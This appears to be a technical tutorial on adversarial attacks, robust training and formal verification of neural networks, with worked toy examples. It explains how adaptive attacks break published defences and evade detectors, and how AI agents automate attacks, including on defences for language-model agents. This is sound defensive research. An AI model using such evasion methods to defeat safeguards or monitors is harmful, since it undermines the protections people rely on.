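# Adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification of numerical AI models

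## The three tasks and the property they share

A numerical AI model computes its output by arithmetic on learned numbers. The most common kind, the neural network, passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by learned numbers (the weights), adds more learned numbers, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The code for this is short, and two networks with the same layout share it even if one works well and the other badly. The difference is in the weights, so a programmer can't find the bug in a line of code. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million weights, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between programs that prove statements about networks.

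Developers therefore judge a model mostly by the share of examples it gets right on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. That share is an average over the collected inputs, which may be enough for a photo app. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding a collision, the worst output that any admissible input can produce matters more, and failures limited to a small region of inputs barely change an average. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After changes of at most 0.0078 per pixel, about two steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, the classifier labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. A test set would not contain the altered picture unless someone had searched for it.

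Picking the model with the best average performance does not help much either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey by Vidal and Ferry (2026), points out that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ markedly in robustness. Adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification deal with the worst case directly, and all three start from a precise statement of what the model must do.

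### One question behind every property

Such a statement is a property, or specification: a condition that the output must satisfy for every input in a given region C. To turn it into something a computer can work on, the engineer attaches a margin to it. The margin h(x) is a number, computed from the model's output at x, that is positive exactly when the property holds at x. The question then always has the same form:

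Is h(x) > 0 for every x in C?

An input in C with a zero or negative margin is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property. Proving the property requires showing that the smallest margin over all inputs in C is positive, and C usually contains infinitely many inputs.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that a wide class of properties fits this form. If the output y must satisfy one linear inequality, c·y > b, the margin is c·y − b, which one extra layer at the end of the network can compute. If several inequalities must all hold, the margin is the smallest of their separate margins, and if at least one must hold, it is the largest. Any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities can be reduced to one number this way. A positive minimum over the inputs also gives the amount by which the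 property holds in the worst case.

Take the robustness of a classifier. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest. For an image a with correct class y, the region is every image within a distance ε of a, where distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. The property is that y keeps the highest score. That makes one inequality per rival class, so

h(x) = the smallest value of (score of y at x) − (score of j at x), over all classes j other than y.

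If a sloth picture scores 4.1 for sloth, 2.3 for bear and 3.6 for race car, its margin is 0.5. The region contains too many images to try them all. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour pictures, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a common choice of ε is 8/255, or eight brightness steps up or down. Each number can then take up to 17 whole-number values, which allows up to 17^3072 images, a count with 3,780 digits.

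Much of the research concerns this one property, but the form does not require a small perturbation. Suppose a network steers a vehicle, and the steering command f(x) must stay below a limit L in both directions. The region is every state the vehicle can be in, and the margin is L − |f(x)|. Ladner and colleagues list several contest problems of this sort. In one, from Collins Aerospace, a network estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, and the estimate must fall in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Another concerns networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, where a larger input must produce a larger output. This property is called monotonicity. Its margin is f(x′) − f(x), which takes two runs of the network, and its region is a set of pairs in which x′ exceeds x by some set amount. The version of the contest's file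 format released in 2026 can directly express properties that involve two runs, which the old version could not.

### The division of 2019

Kohli and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published their division of the field in March 2019. They define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a model's specification, so a model with a perfect test score can still have one. Based on this definition, they set three tasks: testing efficiently whether a model is consistent with its specification, training models that are consistent with theirs, and proving that they are.

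| Family | What goes in | What comes out | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | A model, a property, and an attack (an algorithm that searches the region) | A counterexample, or nothing | With a counterexample: the property is false. With nothing: this search failed |
| Robust learning | Training data, a property, and a model to train | A model with different weights | Nothing yet about whether the new model has the property |
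| Formal verification | A model, a property, and a time limit | "Proved", "violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown" | "Proved": the region contains no counterexample. "Violated": the property is false. "Unknown": nothing either way |

A counterexample is easy to trust because anyone can run the network on it and check the output. When two verifiers in the contest disagree, the organisers therefore accept the answer "violated" only if its counterexample passes their own check. A search that finds no counterexample is much weaker evidence that none exists. As Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, finding n failing inputs shows that at least n inputs fail, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper limit on how many fail.

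Robust learning differs from the other two tasks because it changes a model rather than evaluating it. The training procedure may use counterexamples found by an attack or a computed bound on the worst case, but either way it produces a new set of weights. Good results during training are encouraging, but they concern only the training examples. Finding out how the finished model behaves around new inputs still requires attacking or verifying it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction in its survey of verification, which excludes both the generation of test cases and the retraining of networks.

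A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) ranks soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification methods from the standpoint of safety. An unsound verifier can certify a broken model, whereas an incomplete one wastes effort on an "unknown". The contest's scoring reflects this difference by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

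People use incomplete verifiers because complete verification can take too much computation. For networks built from the usual piecewise-linear parts, the problem is NP-hard, as Bunel and colleagues note, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The verifier that Kohli and colleagues describe is sound, but it is incomplete because its bound is sometimes too loose to prove a true property. In practice, even a complete verifier runs under a time limit, and it also returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

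### Why the truth lies between attack and proof

An attack evaluates the margin at actual inputs. The lowest value it finds can therefore never lie below the true minimum, though it lies above it whenever the search has missed the worst input. A sound verifier works from the opposite side. It computes a limit that covers every output the network can produce, and usually some that it cannot, so the limit may be lower than the true minimum but never higher. For each region:

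verifier's lower limit ≤ true minimum of h ≤ lowest margin the attack found.

The property holds if the verifier's lower bound is positive, and fails if the attack's value is zero or negative. If the bound is zero or negative and the attack's value is positive, the case remains undecided.

The same ordering holds for a whole test set. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and on which a given attack finds no counterexample. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no counterexample exists. The true robust accuracy lies between them, and the empirical figure can be far too high. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

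The size of the gap depends heavily on how the model was trained. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The first, trained only on images produced by an attack, classified 78.16% of unaltered images correctly and 41.62% under AutoAttack, a popular attack for measuring robustness. The verifier, with up to 600 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first 500 images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about 42%. The second, trained partly on computed bounds, scored 36.80% under attack and 35.8% by proof, which leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point, but it classified only 55.13% of unaltered images correctly.

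Comparing the figures in these pairs takes some care, because the attack figures cover the full test set and the proofs cover only its first 500 images. On TinyImageNet, another image collection, De Palma reports 32.6% by proof and 32.30% under attack for the network trained on bounds. The proof figure could not exceed the attack figure if both covered the same images.

Certified accuracy can also mislead when used to rank models. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, using the verifier that won the 2026 contest with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier proved 66.04% of cases and left 6.58% undecided for the narrower network, compared with 60.28% and 14.33% for the wider one. Adding the undecided cases gives upper limits of 72.62% and 74.61% on their true robust accuracy. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two despite its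 lower certified accuracy, because certified accuracy depends in part on how easy a network is to verify.

### Sorting by stage of development

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) instead sorts assurance methods by the stage at which an engineer uses them: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Methods that make a model robust belong to model learning, while tests and formal proofs both belong to model verification. After a failure in either, the engineer goes back to the data or the training.

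This scheme covers work that the DeepMind division leaves out, such as collecting representative data and monitoring a model's inputs in service. It also treats translating a requirement into tests and mathematical properties as a separate task, whereas the DeepMind division mostly starts from a list of specifications. But it uses "verification" for both tests and proofs, while Goodfellow and Papernot use the word for what testing cannot provide, so a document that calls a model "verified" may mean either. The DeepMind division is better for working out what a given result establishes, because it never gives a failed search for counterexamples and a proof the same name.

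### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input x, one hidden neuron, and a direct link from input to output:

m(x) = 0.3 + 0.2x − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1, with w = 1.2.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most common nonlinear step in these networks. It replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged, so ReLU(−0.3) = 0 and ReLU(0.3) = 0.3. The hidden neuron therefore contributes nothing until x exceeds 0.5. The output m is the margin, and the property is that m(x) > 0 on the whole region. One can read m as the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, and the region as every input within ε = 1 of 0.

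| x | 0.3 + 0.2x | ReLU(x − 0.5) | m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.3 + 0.2x up to x = 0.5, rising from 0.1 to 0.4. Beyond that point it is 0.9 − x, which falls to zero at x = 0.9 and reaches the true minimum of −0.1 at x = 1. The property fails only for x from 0.9 to 1.

The average margin over the region is 0.225, well above zero. An input drawn uniformly at random has a 5% chance of being a counterexample, and twenty such draws have about a 36% chance of finding none. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) also describes statistical verification, which estimates the probability that the condition holds within the region. The correct estimate here is 95%, while a formal verifier should return "violated".

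A smaller weight would repair the network. At x = 1 the margin equals 0.5 − 0.5w, so the property holds for every w below 1.

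## Adversarial testing: searching for an input that breaks the property

The simplest way to look for a counterexample is to draw inputs at random and compute the margin at each. Suppose that n independent draws all give a positive margin. If each draw hits a counterexample with probability p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The value of p at which this chance falls to 5% is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

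p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A thousand clean tests give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes three million clean tests. On the example network, twenty draws all come back clean about 36% of the time. The tester can then correctly state a limit of 14% (the approximation gives 15%), even though the property is false.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution the tester sampled. An adversary chooses the input, so a counterexample that random sampling would almost never find is as useful to them as a common one.

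With images, counterexamples can be that rare. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the margin is linear, with each number raising or lowering it at the same rate g. Moving every number by ε in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by 3,072·g·ε. A random perturbation moves about half of the numbers in the direction that raises the margin, so the effects mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total effect is √(3,072/3)·g·ε = 32·g·ε, which is 96 times smaller than the worst possible drop. If the original margin is half of that drop, counterexamples exist, but the chance that a random perturbation finds one is below 10^−166. Real networks are not linear, but the same cancelling occurs wherever the margin is roughly linear across the region. Kohli and colleagues report a similar gap for trained agents, where a directed search took minutes to find failures that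 random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely.

### Following the gradient

A directed search uses the gradient of the margin, written ∇h(x), to choose which way to move. The gradient lists how fast the margin changes with each input number. Backpropagation, which also computes the updates in training, produces the whole list at once. PGD (projected gradient descent) uses the gradient as follows.

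1. Start at the given input, or at a random point in the region C.
2. Compute the margin and its gradient. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and return the counterexample.
3. Move every input number by a step size α in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, reset it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of steps runs out.

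Steps 3 and 4 together make the update formula:

x_(k+1) = Proj_C( x_k − α · sign(∇h(x_k)) )

In the linear picture above, a single step of size ε reaches the worst input. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The slopes of a real network change as the input changes, so attackers take many small steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives 1,000 steps as an example.

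Many attacks maximize the training loss instead of minimizing the margin. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, prefer the margin because a network's raw scores respond more linearly to the input than its probabilities do. Carlini and Wagner's attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, balancing its size against the loss.

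The example network shows how PGD can fail even when every gradient is correct. Its margin m(x) has slope 0.2 to the left of x = 0.5 and slope −1 to the right. From x = 0 with α = 0.25, the search visits −0.25, −0.5, −0.75 and −1, where the projection holds it. The margin there is 0.1, so PGD finds no counterexample, although the property fails from 0.9 to 1. More steps or a different step size would not help, because the slope at every point it visits moves the search left. If the tester widened the region, PGD from x = 0 would first find a counterexample at a distance of 1.5, although the nearest is 0.9 away.

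The usual remedy is to restart the search from random points. A quarter of the region lies to the right of 0.5, and any start there leads to the failure.

| Search on the example network | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|
| PGD from x = 0 | 100% |
| PGD from one random start | 75% |
| PGD from ten random starts | 5.6% |
| 20 random samples | 36% |
| 80 random samples | 1.7% |

The last row makes the comparison fairer. Ten restarts of eight steps each need 80 gradient computations, and 80 random samples miss less often than those restarts do. Random sampling is the better attack when there is one input number, but with 3,072 it is hopeless, as the linear picture shows, and the attack needs the gradient. Restarts matter there too. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack can often lower a model's measured accuracy by 10% or more.

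Accuracy "under PGD" depends on the number of steps, the step size, the restarts and the loss, and two papers may differ in all of them. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to remove this variation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as an ensemble of complementary attacks with no parameters to tune, and adds that many models that had looked reliable lost much of their measured robustness under it. An image counts as robust only if every attack in the ensemble fails on it.

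### Attacks that use no gradients

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and observe its outputs cannot compute its gradient, and must use a black-box attack. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) divides these attacks into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based ones. Score-based attacks use the model's scores for each query, while decision-based attacks use only the chosen class. Transfer-based attacks compute counterexamples on a substitute model and try them on the target. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so surviving one is weak evidence that the property holds.

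Black-box attacks are also useful to developers with full access, because they still work when the gradient is missing or misleading. Uesato and colleagues used a score-based method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and evaluates the margin a probe distance d away on either side. The difference gives an estimate of the gradient:

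g = v · (h(x + d·v) − h(x − d·v)) / (2d)

The attack averages this over many random vectors, takes a step against the average, projects back into the region and repeats.

Because d is not infinitely small, the estimate can reflect a drop that the gradient at x does not. In the example network at x = 0 with d = 0.8, the margin is 0.1 at x = 0.8 and 0.14 at x = −0.8. The estimated slope is −0.025, so the search moves right and, with suitable steps, reaches the failure. About 52% of starting points lead to the failure, compared with 25% for PGD. With d = 0.1, the estimate at x = 0 is 0.2, the same as the gradient, and the advantage disappears.

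### How weak attacks misled researchers

A small change to the example network can make it look more robust without repairing it. Rounding the margin to three decimals leaves the failures practically where they were, but it turns the output into a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves from its starting point. PGD then succeeds only if it starts at a counterexample, which happens about 5% of the time, and the chance that ten restarts all miss rises from 5.6% to about 60%. Researchers call this gradient masking.

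For several years, published defences kept failing for reasons of this kind. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detectors they tested, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), each detector failed once the attacker optimised against the statistic it measured. Uesato and colleagues, for example, attacked a detector that flagged images to which a separate model assigned low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD counterexamples while rejecting 1% of normal images. They then added the improbability score to the quantity that PGD minimises, so that it searched for images that were both misclassified and probable, and the detector caught none of the resulting images.

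An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

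Athalye and colleagues chose a repair according to what had made the gradient unusable. When a step such as rounding had no useful slope, they ran it normally in the forward direction but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. In the rounded example network, treating the rounded margin as unrounded restores PGD's 25% success rate per start. When a defence altered the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in other variables to remove the chain.

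Uesato and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently in 2018. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case risk minus the risk measured with that attack, so a model with high obscurity has many counterexamples that the attack fails to find. In their tests, the accuracy of four defences fell to 10% or less.

| Defence | Images and ε | Accuracy under the earlier type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
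|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable ones) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% |
| Guided denoiser (a network that cleans the image) | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% (SPSA) |

The guided denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know the defence. Uesato and colleagues broke it with an existing attack, PGD, by running it through the denoiser and classifier together, whereas the earlier test had attacked only the classifier. The exception among the defences was adversarial training, which trains a model on the counterexamples that an attack finds. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against it, and for only 0.2% of images did SPSA succeed where PGD had failed. Athalye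 and colleagues also found no sign of masked gradients in adversarial training.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) stated that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect" and gave guidelines for testing. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no papers proposing defences tried adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet they circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences.

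One of the thirteen replaced ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the output jump when the input changes slightly. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations around each point smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone achieves far higher accuracy, so the extra defence had made the model less robust.

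Another defence was a detector that added noise to an image and checked whether the scores shifted suspiciously. Its paper claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary PGD drives the wrong class to an abnormally high score, which is easy to spot. The detector's designers had made PGD resistant to noise but kept the same objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that reproduced the scores of a normal image from another class, averaging over the noise. This attack fooled the classifier every time and was never flagged. Running the earlier attack for longer would not have found such a perturbation, because it was minimising the wrong quantity.

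### Automating the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated and always require tuning to the defence at hand. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) have since tested this claim with AI agents. Their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 others that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must write a working attack. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

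In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real implementations. The earlier version gives stage-by-stage results for a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 51 real defences, the agent got 31 to run in usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient. No agent in that version broke any of the 16 defences written in an old release of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the release did not contain.

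These are largely problems of handling old code, and better coding agents will probably get past many of them. The 37% is a result for models from mid-2025, not an upper limit. The benchmark may also run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings, so the figure does not mean that 37% of the original defences are worthless. Some defences had published breaks that the agents could have seen in training, although supplying the attack paper directly did not significantly improve the success rate. Still, the general claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated no longer holds.

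Work on language models mostly supports the same conclusion. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the agents did significantly worse without access to the earlier methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that skilled people still routinely succeed where automated attacks have failed. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences for language-model agents with an automated adaptive attack that needs few resources, and found that some of them, especially system-level ones, did provide protection.

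Research on defences against the reconstruction of training data has made the same mistake. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers tested these defences with fixed attacks and settings, even though the defences changed the gradients that the attacks follow.

### The canary audit of 2026

All of these results came from stronger attacks on ordinary images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, kept the attack standard and changed the training data. Their canaries are training images with deliberately wrong labels, chosen using a reference model trained beforehand on the correct labels. For each image, they estimate the lowest margin that a perturbation could reach if the reference model were linear, which is the margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The images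 with the lowest estimates become canaries, and each receives the wrong label that the reference model ranks highest.

The audited model then goes through adversarial training on the altered data. Afterwards, PGD takes 20 steps from each canary the model has learned, to make the model predict the canary's original, correct label.

Canaries made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 of 50,000 images. The model learned the false label for 337 of them (67.40%). PGD restored the correct label for 307 of those (91.10%) within the usual ε of 8/255. The same model's ordinary attack success rate was 36.82%.

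The 36.82% is the share of correctly classified test images that an attack turns into errors, while the 91.10% is the share of errors, planted by the auditors and learned by the model, that an attack turns back into correct answers. The second figure therefore does not show that the true attack success rate is 91%. The images also differ, since the audit selects training images whose classification should be easy to change. And a canary's false label contradicts what the model learns from the rest of its class, so it should be easy to undo. Attacking the same images in a model trained on their true labels would help separate the effect of the selection from that of the false label.

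Jung and Szyller argue that the audit reveals differences that standard measures miss. Three variants of adversarial training had similar attack success rates, between 35% and 39%, but recovery rates of 91.10%, 88.59% and 64.29%. The variants with lower recovery rates had learned more of the canaries (67.40%, 80.60% and 98.00%, in the same order). The variant with the lowest recovery rate may have memorised its false labels more firmly, which would not be a sign of robustness. The audit better supports the narrower claim that an average over test images can look stable even when the model's predictions are easy to change at particular points near the training data. With no more than half of the usual ε, PGD restored the correct label for 61.13% of the learned canaries.

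### What a failed search shows

A failed search gives only an upper bound on the lowest margin. If n independent random restarts all fail, the 3/n rule also gives an approximate upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the share of starting points from which this attack would succeed. For ten failed restarts on the example network, the exact bound is 26%, which is consistent with the true share of 25%. This result does not limit the share of inputs that fail or show whether a different attack would succeed.

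How much a failure should count therefore depends on the attack. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would have found counterexamples if the model had any. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of a test that would not have:

- a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps;
- a black-box attack beats one with full access;
- random sampling finds counterexamples where gradient attacks find none;
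- a much larger ε does not raise the success rate;
- the attack falls short of 100% even when it may change the image without limit.

The example network shows the third symptom when PGD starts only from x = 0. A model with none of these symptoms has passed a better test, but Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not cover every case of masked gradients.

Chistyakova and Pautov's Contract And Conquer is a black-box attack that comes with a proof of success. It first trains a small surrogate model to reproduce the target's outputs on the original image and 299 others close to it. An ordinary gradient attack then finds a counterexample on the surrogate, and one query checks whether it also works on the target. If it does not, Contract And Conquer adds the target's output to the surrogate's training data, shrinks the search region around the failed point, and repeats.

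The proof rests on the shrinking. Let δ be the starting radius, t < 1 the factor by which the radius shrinks each round, γ a limit on how fast the surrogate's scores can change, and c a guaranteed level of confidence: on its training data, the surrogate's top score leads by more than 2c. After enough rounds,

t^(j−1) · δ < c/γ

and the surrogate cannot change its answer between one round's point and the next. The earlier point is already in the training data, so the surrogate gives it the same label as the target does. If the new point is a counterexample for the surrogate, the target must have mislabelled the earlier one.

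The lemma guarantees success only if the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the target is correct everywhere in the region, this condition fails once the radius is small enough, because the surrogate must then be correct throughout the remaining search region and the gradient attack has nothing to find. An attacker therefore cannot use the lemma to establish in advance that a given model is breakable.

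The experiments used t = 0.99, at which halving the radius takes 69 rounds. On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network that returned only its chosen class, the method found a counterexample every time, using about 488 queries on average. The four rival configurations, none of which had a proof, also found one every time. The method's counterexamples were closer to the original images, with the largest pixel change averaging 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.180 for the best rival. The 0.153 average is about five times the common ε of 8/255. It also exceeds the starting radius of 0.125, so some of the counterexamples lie outside the region that the lemma covers, unless the radius and the pixel change are measured on different scales.

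## Formal verification: bounding every possible output

An attack runs the network on one input at a time, so it can't check every input in a region that contains infinitely many. A verifier instead starts with the whole region C, computes a set containing every value the first layer can produce from it, and repeats this layer by layer until it has a set containing every possible margin. If every margin in that set is positive, the property holds for every input in C.

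The sets need a simple shape for a computer to handle them, so they usually contain values that the network can never produce. If some of these extra values are negative margins, the verifier cannot determine whether the property fails or the set is too large.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest useful set is an interval for each neuron. Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes the inputs of a layer by their centres μ and radii r, so that each input i lies between μ_i − r_i and μ_i + r_i. For an affine layer, which computes Wx + b, the outputs have

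centre μ′ = Wμ + b and radius r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The signs do not matter for the radius because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost of the whole calculation at about two ordinary runs of the network.

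In the example network, m(x) = 0.3 + 0.2x − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The hidden neuron receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. The direct link contributes at least 0.1 after adding the constant, and the hidden neuron subtracts at most 0.5w. IBP's lower bound on the margin is therefore

0.1 − 0.5w.

With the original weight, w = 1.2, this gives −0.5, although the true minimum is −0.1. With w = 0.8, the true minimum is 0.1, so the property holds, but IBP gives −0.3 and cannot prove it. The error arises in the last step. The direct link is lowest at x = −1 and the hidden neuron subtracts most at x = 1, but IBP adds the two worst cases as if one input could produce both. IBP therefore proves the property only for weights below 0.2, although it holds for every weight below 1.

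Gowal and colleagues avoid one common case of this error by merging the subtraction of class scores into the network's last layer before computing the bound. Suppose two classes score 3 + a and 1 + a, where a lies between 0 and 5. Bounding the scores separately gives a worst-case margin of 3 − 6 = −3. Subtracting them first cancels a and gives a margin of 2.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives much tighter bounds on a network trained to minimise them, so developers also use IBP as a training loss. On other networks, the errors usually build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

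### Straight lines instead of intervals

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Consider a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always on and returns z. If u is at most zero, it is always off and returns zero. In both cases it is already a straight line, so there is nothing to approximate. If l is negative and u positive, the verifier encloses it between two lines:

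αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope α in this range is valid.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that carries these lines back to the input. It finds a lower bound on the margin as follows.

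1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU by a line. Where its weight in the sum is positive, use the lower line; where it is negative, use the upper line.
3. Substitute the affine layer that feeds those ReLUs, which turns the sum into a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

The result is a single linear function A·x + c that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the region. For all inputs within ε of x₀, its minimum has a closed form:

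A·x₀ − ε·(sum of the absolute values of A) + c.

The method first computes the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron by treating each neuron in turn as the output. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. It also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the bounding lines.

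In the example network, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper line is 0.25(x + 1). The hidden neuron has a negative weight in the margin, so this is the line to use:

m(x) ≥ 0.3 + 0.2x − 0.25w(x + 1).

With w = 1.2, the right-hand side simplifies to −0.1x, which has a minimum of −0.1 at x = 1. The verifier then runs the actual network at x = 1, gets −0.1 again and returns "violated" with a real counterexample. With w = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.1 for every x, which proves the property.

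The relaxation is exact here for a special reason. Because the network subtracts its only ReLU, the margin bends downwards and reaches its minimum at one end of the region, and the upper line touches the ReLU at both ends. When a network adds a ReLU, the choice of α starts to matter. Take a second network with the same hidden neuron:

g(x) = 0.2 − 0.3x + ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1.

Its margin falls to 0.05 at x = 0.5 and then rises, so it stays positive and the property holds. Replacing the ReLU by α(x − 0.5) gives a lower bound of −0.1 for α = 0 and −1 for α = 1. Both bounds are negative, so neither proves the property. With α = 0.3 the slopes cancel and the bound is 0.05, the true minimum, which proves it.

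CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. This quick rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the ε they could certify by up to 26% over an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, however, the average certified ε was only 0.00169, less than half of one brightness step. The rule also fails on g, where it sets α to 0.

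*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead optimises the slopes. The bound is a function of all the α values, so its gradient shows which way to move each one. On g, the bound rises steadily as 0.5α − 0.1 from α = 0 to α = 0.3. This method, now known as α-CROWN, takes projected gradient steps much like PGD, but it adjusts the slopes used in the proof rather than the input. Every permitted α gives a valid bound, so stopping early only makes the bound looser.

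The slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, and therefore how tightly the lines there fit. Xu and colleagues adjust the slopes, l and u together. A linear programming (LP) solver, which finds the exact optimum of a problem with linear constraints, would have to hold l and u fixed. On one of their test problems, the optimised slopes soon gave a tighter bound than an LP solver using the initial l and u.

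### Why better slopes are not enough

For an undecided ReLU, the lower bounds ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z form a triangle with the upper line. This triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Optimising the slopes can at best give the tightest bounds these triangles allow, and those bounds can still be loose.

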